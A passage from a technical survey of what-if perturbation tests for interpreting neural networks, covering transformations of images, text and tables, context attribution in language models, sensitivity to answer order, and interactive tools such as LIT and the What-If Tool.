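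Wrapping the image around, as was done for the 91.4% figure for XCiT-Small, keeps every pixel but creates a seam where opposite edges meet. Michaeli and Soudry therefore also moved the cropping window, as if a camera had moved, and tried shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Among the transformers they compared, a plain vision transformer was affected most when the cropping window moved, but it did better than several newer designs with fractional shifts. Anyone who claims that one network tolerates shifts better than another should therefore say how they shifted the images.

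If a transformer's patches are 16 pixels wide, a shift of 16 pixels moves the contents of each patch intact into the next one and changes only their positions, while a shift of 8 pixels splits the contents of each patch between two patches. A test that uses only multiples of 16 will make the transformer look more tolerant of shifts than it is, so the test should also include other distances.

### Do multimodal models recognise a rotation?

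Multimodal models answer questions about images in words, so a tester can also ask them whether an image is upright. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) did this in *RotBench* with 50 photographs, each shown in four orientations, with angles measured anticlockwise. The models had four answers to choose from, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
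| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The models mainly confused the two sideways orientations. Accuracy improved when Niu and colleagues rotated each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked the models about each version, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took a majority vote. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 86% at 270° but fell slightly to 80% at 180°.

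Later tests found similar weaknesses. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) asked models whether rotating one image could produce another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true rotations of printed letters and 70% for handwritten characters from many alphabets. The models' main error was missing real rotations, and they rarely said "yes" when the characters were different. They did well on photographs but much worse on sketches. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) found that 24 models performed poorly overall on questions about which way objects face, and *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that nine models struggled to work out what a picture would show after a half turn. Newer models may do better.

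A rotation can leave a trace in the network even when the model answers a question about orientation wrongly. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) examined the visual encoders that turn images into numbers for the language part of such models. A simple linear formula could recover the rotation from those numbers to within 3°, although the complete models failed the task. Asking a model whether it sees a difference is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its outputs.

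Those outputs can change considerably. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) flipped images vertically and measured the effect on MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on average across nine models, a larger drop than for 39 of 42 severe forms of damage, such as distortion. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because a vertical flip makes text hard to read and reverses "above" and "below". In a single test, the tester should first check whether the right answer has changed, as it does when a 6 is rotated by 180° and becomes a 9.

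### Lining up the maps

If the image has moved, the attribution map should have moved with it. Comparing the old and new maps pixel by pixel would count that movement as a change in the interpretation. The tester can avoid this by applying the same transformation to the old map, or by undoing the transformation on the new one. Equivariance is the property that the two maps then match exactly:

$$m(gx)=g\,m(x)$$

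Here m is the map and g is the transformation. Quarter turns, flips and wrap-around shifts only rearrange the map's entries, so both ways of lining up the maps give the same similarity score. For other angles, the map needs interpolation too, and the comparison should cover only the area visible in both images.

Changes of scale need one more correction. If a photograph doubles in width and height, each original pixel becomes four. If the output stays the same, Shapley values and integrated gradients should give each of the four about a quarter of the original attribution. A tester who uses Euclidean distance has to allow for that factor.

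*What DINO saw* (2026) used the second approach, undoing the transformation, on a network's internal features instead of its attributions. It transformed photographs, computed features for each patch with the vision transformer DINOv2, moved the features back to their original places and used them to outline objects. The overlap with the true outlines barely changed after a wrap-around shift (from 0.762 to 0.760), but fell to 0.476 after an upside-down flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. The features therefore followed a shift well enough for this task, but not a flip or a turn. One general reason is that the position codes of transformers break rotational symmetry, which *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) discusses.

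### Scoring invariance and equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned these properties into two scores. For a set G of transformations, with |G| members, they are

$$\mathrm{Inv}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(m(gx),\,m(x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos\big(m(gx),\,g\,m(x)\big)$$

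Both scores average the cosine similarity over all the transformations, and 1 is best. The invariance score measures how similar the explanation stays, and the equivariance score measures how closely it moves with the input. Attribution maps should be equivariant. Invariance suits explanations that have no position, such as a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

The function from the worked example, f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃, shows how to calculate the scores. Its input (1, 1, 2) has three wrap-around shifts, including the one that moves nothing:

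| Shift to the right | Input | Output | Expected map | Actual map | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 7 | (2, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | 0.95 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 1) | 6 | (1, 2, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | 0.80 |

The equivariance score is the average of the last column, 0.92. It is high partly because the first row is always 1 for a method without randomness, and because maps with only positive entries tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. The invariance score is also 0.92, so these maps match the unmoved original about as well as the moved one.

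As before, the mismatches come from the function, which is not shift-invariant, rather than from the interpretation method. A low equivariance score counts against the method only if the network's output stays the same.

### When the baseline does not move with the input

Crabbé and van der Schaar ensured this by testing networks designed to be invariant. In one example, they shifted a picture of a T-shirt and the network gave "T-shirt" exactly the same probability as before, but the map from a method called Gradient Shap changed visibly. Gradient Shap averages gradients using randomly drawn baselines, so part of the change might also appear if the method ran twice on the unshifted picture. The noise floor therefore matters here too.

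They prove that common gradient and removal methods are equivariant under three conditions:

- The network is exactly invariant to the transformation.
- The transformation only rearranges the features, as wrap-around shifts, flips and quarter turns do.
- The transformation leaves the baseline unchanged.

A plain black baseline image meets the last condition because shifting it doesn't change it. A photograph doesn't meet it, and neither does an average of many portraits, since its blurred face has a definite position.

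The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ illustrates the effect of the baseline. Its value stays the same when its three inputs are reordered, so it gives 5 for both (1, 1, 2) and the shifted input (2, 1, 1).

| Baseline | Map of (1, 1, 2) | Expected after the shift | Actual map | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.00 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 3) | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | 0.65 |

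With the second baseline, the first feature of the original input equals its baseline value, so its attribution is zero. After the shift, a different feature equals its baseline value and gets zero instead. The map changes because the baseline did not shift with the input, even though the function responds to both inputs in the same way.

The experiments covered heartbeat recordings, molecules, 3D point clouds, film reviews and images. Crabbé and van der Schaar show the scores as box plots, with this pattern for the exactly invariant networks:

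| Explanation | Score that should be 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps with an unchanging baseline | Equivariance | 1, as the proof requires |
| Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which use random baselines | Equivariance | Often below 1 |
| Influential training examples, found from the network's loss | Invariance | 1 |
| Similar training examples or human-named concepts, found from an internal layer | Invariance | 1 only if that layer is itself invariant |

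Most networks that people test are only approximately invariant, and the results for these networks were worse. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a convolutional network on randomly shifted inputs until its predictions were almost invariant, but its attribution maps were still far from equivariant. In another network, the gradients lost their equivariance during training while the predictions barely changed.

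For example, the output of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. For a real network, the tester should measure how the map changes under several harmless shifts before drawing strong conclusions from how it changes under the shift being tested.

### Averaging over transformations

Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose a remedy, which is to compute the explanation for every transformed version of the input and average the results:

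$$m_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}m(gx)$$

The average is the same whichever version the tester starts from. They tried this on concept detectors for heartbeats and clothing images, and invariance rose steadily as they included more shifts, reaching 1 when they included all of them. They still prefer methods that are robust by design and recommend averaging only when the network itself is invariant.

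Applying the formula directly to an attribution map would smear the highlighted areas across the image, so the tester has to undo each transformation before averaging. In the example with f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃, the three maps become (2, 1, 2), (2, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 2), and their average is (1.67, 1.67, 2.67). This averaged map is perfectly equivariant, but it adds up to 6, not to the original output of 5. It explains the function's average output over the three shifts, so it hides the sensitivity to position that a what-if test is meant to find.

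*DAVE* (2026) applies a local version of this idea to vision transformers. It averages over small transformations, such as slight rotations, and keeps the parts of the attribution that move consistently with the image. This should remove artefacts of the method. But if the network responds to where an object falls on the patch grid, averaging may also remove evidence of this.

### Do matching maps mean the same evidence?

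Recent work on transformers has tried to separate changes in the map from changes in the network. *HiLRP* (2026) introduces a method that passes the output back through the network's layers to the pixels. Its equivariance also depends on the network's behaviour, which the researchers tested on Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. When they shifted images by whole windows, the network's internal calculation drifted by 0.07. The HiLRP maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The correlation fell as the drift increased, as it should if the map follows the network. However, shifts by whole windows are the easiest case, so these results are weaker evidence about shifts that cut across the windows.

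In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to change the network instead of the attribution method. They searched each training image for a small set of regions that supported the prediction, transformed the image, and trained the network to rely on the corresponding regions in the same order. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, their measure of attribution stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage points. On two convolutional networks, the training raised accuracy on transformed images by 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points, a small practical gain in robustness.

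Jiao and colleagues warn that two matching maps do not prove that the network used the same evidence, particularly if the maps come from a method such as Grad-CAM, which may not reflect the decision well. The earlier check of nullifying a highlighted region also works here. If both maps highlight the dog's head, covering it should lower the output by a similar amount before and after the rotation.

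## Text, tables and prompts to language models

In a what-if test, a tester can change words or table columns instead of pixels, but text has no equivalent of a black or blurred patch. A tester who removes a word must either close the gap or fill it with other text.

Researchers altered text in this way well before large language models. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li and colleagues erased words, phrases, hidden units or single numbers in a word's internal representation, and measured the effect on the network's decision. The erased part had contributed to the decision if the decision got worse without it, whereas an improvement meant the network had been relying on something it should have ignored. Sridhar and colleagues cite 2021 work by Hase and colleagues for the problem that such altered inputs are out-of-distribution, and for one remedy,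 training the network on masked inputs.

### Deleting, masking and refilling words

Deleting "not" from "The plot was not very good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "good" instead leaves a fragment, so the output could change because of the lost word or the broken grammar. Deletion also shifts every later word to an earlier position. Language models encode the position of each token (a word or part of a word), so the position codes of these unedited words change too.

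A placeholder with as many tokens as the text it replaces keeps the later words in the same positions. Sridhar and colleagues used the string UNKWORDS, but their MCal results showed that this string can itself bias a model towards certain answers. A filler such as "something" reads more naturally but may break the grammar or add its own meaning.

The third option is to average the output over words that a language model finds plausible in the gap, as prediction difference analysis does with image patches. Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was cold" a 0.90 probability of being a negative review. The language model replaces "cold" with "hot", "cold" or "delicious", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier's outputs for them are 0.30, 0.90 and 0.05. The average is 0.43, a drop of 0.47. Part of the effect is missing because the average includes the original word with a weight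 of 0.3. Leaving it out and rescaling the other two weights gives an average of 0.23 and a drop of 0.67.

Removing a whole sentence rarely breaks the grammar, but it can leave a "he" or "this" in the next sentence with nothing to refer to.

### Columns that predict each other

For a table, the usual replacements for a value are the column's mean, a random value from the column, and a value drawn to fit the row's other columns. These lead to different results when columns are correlated.

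Suppose income and rent are both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant has a value of 2 for both. Among applicants with that rent, income would average 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Two models use only income. One outputs income itself, and the other outputs 1 if income is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Replacement for income | Average drop, first model | Average drop, second model |
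|---|---|---|
| Column mean | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Random value from the column | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Value drawn to fit the rent | 0.4 | 0.43 |

Replacing income with a conditional draw makes it look much less important, because rent already predicts most of it. Replacing it with the column mean shows the model's dependence on income more directly, but creates an applicant whose income is 2.7 standard deviations below the value predicted from rent. A model trained on real applicants may behave unpredictably on such an applicant.

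As with the diabetes model earlier, conditional draws can also make a column that the model ignores appear to matter. If the tester keeps only the rent and draws income to fit it, the first model's output averages 1.6, compared with 0 for a random income, even though the model never uses rent. Removing rent while keeping the real income would have no effect with any of the three replacements.

### What to track when the output is a long text

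A language model can write a different text each time, so there is no fixed class score to follow. If the tester has access to token probabilities, the simplest solution is to keep the original answer and compute how likely the model would be to write it again from the modified prompt. For an answer R with tokens r₁ to r_T, a context C and a question Q, the log-probability is

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid C,Q,r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1})$$

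Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. If removing a sentence from the context lowers the last probability to 0.05, the answer becomes ten times less likely and its log-probability falls by 2.3.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) averages the log-probability over the tokens. This makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the same fall of 2.3 would average only 0.012 per token in a 200-token answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also track the probability of a single statement within the answer, given everything the model wrote before it. This suits a question about one fact, but if an earlier sentence already contains the fact, the model can repeat it from there, and its source in the context will seem unimportant.

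The log-probability applies to one exact wording. It can fall because the model now assigns more probability to another wording of the same answer, such as "in the year 1998" instead of "in 1998".

Many commercial interfaces return only text. The tester can then send each version of the prompt many times and count how often a given answer appears. A few precautions matter:

- Decide in advance what counts as the same answer, especially for prose.
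- Start a new conversation for every sample, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
- Alternate between the two versions of the prompt, in case the provider changes the model during the test.

Repeated runs are still needed when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to 0. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, warn that hosted models are not guaranteed to be deterministic even at that setting. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), researchers repeated 493 requests, each asking a model to compare two statements, and the model chose the same statement in 98.6% of cases.

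For long answers, the multi-armed bandit study also uses BERTScore to measure how similar in meaning the new answer is to the original. This avoids sorting answers into categories, but a single wrong date may barely affect the score.

### An answer that falls from 18 in 20 to 7 in 20

A model answers "1998" in 18 of 20 samples. After the tester removes one sentence from the context, it gives that answer in 7 of 20. The rate has fallen from 0.90 to 0.35, a difference of 0.55. The standard error of the difference is

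$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{20}+\frac{0.35\times0.65}{20}}=0.126$$

A rough 95% interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.126, or 0.30 to 0.80. This approximation is poor for small samples with rates near 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for such samples, gives 0.25 to 0.73. If the removal had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0008).

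The removal almost certainly lowered the rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Four times as many samples would halve the width of the interval.

Suppose that removing a control sentence of similar length lowers the rate to 15 in 20. The difference between the two removals is then 0.40, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.62. This difference is the better estimate of what the tested sentence's content contributed, but with 20 samples per version, the interval barely excludes zero.

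Sampled rates can also miss changes when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. A result of 20 in 20 is compatible with any true rate above about 83%, so getting 20 in 20 both before and after an edit is weak evidence that nothing changed. Comparing log-probabilities can reveal a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.95 with one forward pass for each version of the input.

All these intervals describe one prompt. Drawing more samples from it cannot show whether the same kind of sentence would matter in other prompts, so those need to be tested directly.

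### Tracing an answer to parts of its context

Context attribution scores each part of the material in a prompt by how much it contributed to the answer. The most direct method, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time. It needs one model call per part plus one for the original prompt, or 99 calls for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 for a context of that length. Their method, ContextCite, works much like LIME but removes random selections of sentences instead of greying out patches. The weighted sum predicts the log-odds of the original answer, and a penalty pushes most sentences' weights to zero.

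In tests with two small language models on three collections of question-answering and summarisation tasks, 32 copies were enough to match or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity. So few are enough because most answers depend on only a few sentences.

The two methods treat duplicated facts differently. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. A fitted sum, ignoring the penalty, gives each a weight of 0.5, because in random copies that keep each sentence half of the time, the output averages 1 with a given sentence and 0.5 without it.

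These scores measure which parts of the context led to an answer, and those parts may not support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, that sentence should still score highly. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces calls to the full model by first using a smaller model to discard unpromising parts. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of calls can depend on the acceptable error ε instead of the prompt's length, growing in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes about 14 times as many calls. Their proof assumes that the effects of combined removals shrink fast enough, and their method needs gradients, so it cannot run through a text-only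 interface. They tested it on a language model with about one billion parameters.

A full what-if test compares the scores before and after a modification. For ten sentences, the first set of scores requires 11 versions of the context. After the tester removes one sentence, the second set requires nine more versions, each missing that sentence and one other. The test takes 20 passes if the tester uses log-probabilities, or 400 calls if the tester draws 20 samples per version. If another sentence's score rises from near zero, that sentence probably contains the same information as the removed one.

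### Facts the model has already learned

If a model learned a fact in training, removing it from the prompt may change nothing. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained three language models further on cybersecurity documents, then scored passages from those documents mixed with unfamiliar passages.

Four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after the training, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from the three methods based on answer probabilities tended to fall. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights, but they were right at best 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

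Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure because the passage supports the answer as well as it did before. In a what-if test, a lower score can be correct, since the answer may no longer depend on the passage. It would be a mistake to conclude from the lower score that the passage is irrelevant or untrue.

Their results also show why a tester should try keeping only a given passage as well as removing it. On Qwen3-32B before the extra training, keeping only the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the whole context, but removing that passage lost just 7% of the gain. Asking the question with no context is a useful control. If the model still answers "1998" in 18 of 20 samples, the context isn't necessary for that answer.

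### Changing one name or number

Substitution in text usually means writing a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one name, number or fact. *GSM-Agent* (2025) gives typical rules for putting a person's name into a word problem: keep every number, preserve the logic and change only what the new name requires. Changing a number often changes the right answer. When it does, the tester must track the probability of the correct answer to each version, because the probability of the old answer ought to fall.

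Mirzadeh and colleagues built a large test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, by turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generating 50 variants of each. The templates keep the solution procedure and treat names, numbers and other details as parameters (*LPDS*, 2026). Accuracy fell for all 25 models they tested, and the researchers suggested that the models were limited in logical reasoning.

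Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models. A problem that is hard in one version tends to be hard in every version, so 50 variants of it are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. With four other prompt formats, 5 of those 8 no longer showed a significant change.

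They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, as measured by the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 8 and 12 scores 1.98, while one with 80 and 125 scores 4. Controlling for this score removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Some of the apparent weakness in reasoning may therefore have been difficulty with arithmetic.

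A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is robust, particularly with only 100 original problems. The models, such as Gemma 7B and Phi-2, were also fairly old and small, so the results provide little evidence about current ones. The lesson for a single test is to change the name and the number separately, and to replace a number with one of similar size.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that models were less robust to changes in a problem when they solved it through code than when they reasoned in words. The researchers suggest that when a model translates a problem into code incorrectly, the computer runs the wrong solution exactly as written.

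### Changing the order

Reordering parts of an input is the nearest equivalent of shifting an image. Documents, answer options and logical premises often have no natural order, so reordering them should not change the answer, and each document should keep its attribution in its new position. Options such as "all of the above" are exceptions because moving them can change their meaning. Hanna and Feng found such options in 78 of the 1,140 questions in their sample.

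Hanna and Feng presented each question with four of the 24 possible orders of its four answer options. These four orders were rotations, which put every option in every position once. They counted an answer as flipped if the model did not choose the same content in all four orders. Their questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Flipped on MMLU | Flipped on ARC-Challenge |
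|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 30% |

Average accuracy can hide these flips. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the correct answer in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and compares the accuracy. By a similar measure, asking Llama to reason first nearly eliminated its bias in Hanna and Feng's test, cutting the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Yet 53% of its answers still flipped. Accuracy barely varied because changes in different directions cancelled out.

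Some flips come from randomness rather than order. In the JEV study, repeating a request changed 1.4% of choices, while reversing the two statements changed 8.5% to 8.8%. *Medmarks* (2026) made a similar check on medical questions and found that, for Grok 4, reordering had a larger effect than rerunning the same order. It also found that frontier models were sensitive to order, though smaller models tended to be more so.

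The original order isn't always a neutral baseline. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate with the original order than with shuffled ones. The researchers suggest that the original order may have appeared in the model's training data, or may have happened to suit its bias toward certain positions. A tester should therefore compare several orders with each other, not just one new order with the original.

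Longer prompts have more parts that can be changed. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) separately varies the numbering of the labels, the order of the worked examples and their placement relative to the question to isolate each effect. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items at once and found gaps of at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements. The researchers deliberately grouped items by label, so random shuffling would probably have a smaller effect.

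Changing the order of premises in a prompt can also raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy on one type of inference from 0% to about 80%, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell.

*Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a flawed version of it, showing the pairs in both orders. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the original came second.

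## Interactive tools and what they do for the people who use them

Interactive tools let a person change an input and rerun a network without writing new code for each test. They differ in what the user can change and in whether they show a new interpretation or only a new output.

i-Algebra gives the user a query language for attribution maps. Google's What-If Tool, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe in *The What-If Tool* (2019), is an editor for data points, mainly rows of tables. For text, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, introduced LIT, also from Google. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, built Perturber, which renders a 3D scene and passes the picture to a convolutional network.

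| Tool | What the user can change | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| i-Algebra | The window, the network layer or the input used for comparison | Attribution maps |
| What-If Tool | Values in a table, or a whole image | Scores |
| LIT | Text, by hand or automatically | Predictions and attribution maps, side by side |
| Perturber | Camera, lighting, background, shape, texture and more | Predictions and the activity of chosen neurons |

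### i-Algebra's query language

The queries resemble SQL, the standard language for databases. The projection operator, written `select * from f(x) where w`, takes the attribution map of input x under network f and nullifies everything outside the window w.

The i-Algebra query `select l from f(x) left join (select l from f(x'))` compares two inputs, x and x', at layer l of the network. Here, "left join" means the anti-join, which uses each input as the other's baseline. To get a map for layer l, i-Algebra cuts the network off after that layer, connects the layer to the output layer and retrains the new connections, so the map describes a partly retrained network.

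No keyword changes the input itself, so a user who wants to substitute or rotate something has to prepare the modified input elsewhere, run the basic query on both versions and compare the maps.

A "left join" of the original and the modified input omits the most useful information. For the three-feature example with x₂ nullified, the anti-join map of the original input against the modified one is (0, 2, 0), because only x₂ differs between them. This map gives the correct drop of 2, but it omits the fall in x₁'s attribution, which showed that the two features worked together.

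### Editing tables

The What-If Tool lets the user edit, add or delete values, rerun the model and see how much each score changed. The tool works only with a model's inputs and outputs and does not compute attribution maps.

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the What-If Tool on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Changing one person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the score for "high income" from 0.336 to 0.991. The tool also searched the data for the most similar person whom the network classified as a high earner. That person had a capital gain of zero, so a user may be wrong to conclude from the first result that a higher gain always raises the score.

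A plot of the score against capital gain explained the puzzle. The network treated a small gain, but not a gain of zero, as a sign of low income. By default, the tool plots ten evenly spaced values. Gains in this dataset run up to $100,000, so the points would be about $11,000 apart and could miss a dip near $3,000. The user can avoid this by setting a narrower range.

An edit that has no effect can be just as informative. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that one feature's plot was flat for every data point, although the feature should have mattered. Reading the code confirmed that a bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in production.

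### Editing text and prompts

LIT users can rewrite a sentence by hand or use automatic generators, which can translate the sentence into another language and back, replace words, or search for replacements that change the prediction.

Tenney and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier that had correctly labelled all 56 test sentences containing "not". For "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the attribution maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". The classifier responded sensibly when they edited these words. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

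In this example, the maps only helped to choose which words to edit, and the test compared outputs. LIT can also show the maps of both sentences side by side, but a visual comparison has the weaknesses described earlier. LIT's components also run in ordinary scripts, where a user can compute a similarity measure, a noise floor and controls.

LIT also works on whole datasets, which helps when a single edit suggests a wider problem. Tenney and colleagues used it to examine a model that predicts whom a pronoun refers to. In sentences about male-dominated occupations where the pronoun referred to the person with that occupation, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

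The tool is now called the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT). Its code page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, lists support for text, images and tables and describes the project as under active development, though the website of PAIR, the Google group that develops it, calls the support for images and tables preliminary. Version 1.3, released in October 2024 (SourceForge, 2024), added support for examining prompts to models such as Gemini and Llama. The latest What-If Tool release listed in RepositoryStats' *what if tool* dates from October 2021, so LIT is the safer choice for new work.

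Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience* shows how a salience map can guide an edit to a prompt. The prompt contained worked examples of food recommendations, and the map gave the most weight to the analysis in an example that recommended onion soup to someone who disliked onions. The tutorial has the user correct that example. If the answers improve, the correction may have helped even if the map was wrong. Making a similar correction to an example with a low attribution would test the map.

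### Changing a scene

Perturber has more than 20 controls. A user can move the camera around a dog or a vehicle, change the background, remove the texture or morph the dog into a cat. The computer redraws the whole scene after each change, so moving the object leaves no hole or cut edges. However, a network may respond differently to rendered pictures than to photographs, although Sietzen and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a small gap.

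The controls let users separate changes that usually occur together, such as changes in shape and texture. Morphing only a dog's texture into a cat's made a standard network predict a cat breed, while morphing only its shape did not.

Perturber also displays activation maps, which show where in the picture selected neurons respond, but not how much those responses contribute to the prediction. Sietzen and colleagues tried Grad-CAM, but chose activation maps because they need much less computation and can update immediately.

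Users liked the immediate updates in Perturber, but immediate updates confused users in one part of the What-If Tool, where moving a classification threshold constantly rearranged the data points on the screen. Wexler and colleagues replaced that display with a more stable one.

### i-Algebra's three crowd studies

Zhang and colleagues tested i-Algebra on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each study had 50 workers and a total of 1,250 assignments.

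| Task | Queries used | Accuracy | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two disagreeing networks is right | Anti-join | Up about 30% | Conflicting reports |
| Spot manipulated images | Layer selection and windows | Up about 26% | From 60 to 304 seconds |
| Correct an automatic search for tampered training images | Layer selection | 0.586 | Not stated; mostly under 50 seconds |

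In the study of disagreeing networks, workers judged 50 small photographs, and each network was right on half of them. In the comparison condition, workers saw the two networks' ordinary attribution maps. Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that i-Algebra reduced the time taken by more than 29%, but they report no significant change in their results, so the time saving is doubtful. It is also unclear whether accuracy rose by 30 percentage points or by 30% of its former value. From a starting accuracy of 50%, for example, the first would give 80% and the second 65%.

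People who used the queries got better at spotting manipulated images, but they took about five times as long per image. Zhang and colleagues consider the extra time well justified. But people may notice more when they look at an image for longer, whatever tool they use. A comparison group that spent the same time with ordinary maps would show how much the queries contributed.

The study of tampered training images had no comparison condition. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 0.609 (the share of images labelled as tampered that really were) and a recall of 0.634 (the share of tampered images that workers found). Together with the accuracy of 0.586, these figures imply that about 54% of the images were tampered with. Workers were therefore only about five percentage points more accurate than if they had labelled every image as tampered. Labelling every image as tampered would also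 have given a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.70 against the workers' 0.62.

The workers' score also covers only images that the automatic search had misjudged. In practice, nobody knows in advance which images those are, so a reviewer would also see correct decisions and might overturn some.

None of the three studies asked workers to substitute or transform part of an image. Only the windows, which nullify the surroundings, resemble a what-if test, and the study that used them combined them with layer selection. The results therefore support some of i-Algebra's other queries more than its what-if analysis.

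### Learning to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their counterfactual swaps could teach people to recognise birds. In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two species from nine training photographs and then classified five new ones from memory. After a wrong answer during training, the participant received one of three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
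|---|---|
| The regions that the counterfactual method would swap between the two species | 78.8% |
| A Grad-CAM map for the predicted species | 74.3% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1% |

The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, completed an average of 6.2 sessions each. The advantage over plain feedback reached a confidence level of 87%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only 51%, both below the usual 95%. Goyal and colleagues say the comparison with attribution maps needs further study.

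The study was too small to settle that comparison. It collected about 800 test answers across all three kinds of feedback. It would have needed about 1,400 independent answers for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Answers from the same student are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Participants also saw the explanations only after mistakes, which may have weakened any effect.

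In a smaller study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning completed five sessions each. They were also more accurate with the swaps (72.4%) than without explanations (61.7%), though the sample was small.

People can get better at recognizing birds without understanding the network, because a highlighted beak can teach them where to look even if the network relies on something else. A study could test understanding by showing people a photograph, describing a change to it and asking them to predict the network's response. People who had used a what-if tool should then predict more accurately than people who had seen only the network's ordinary outputs.

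### Finding the change one hoped for

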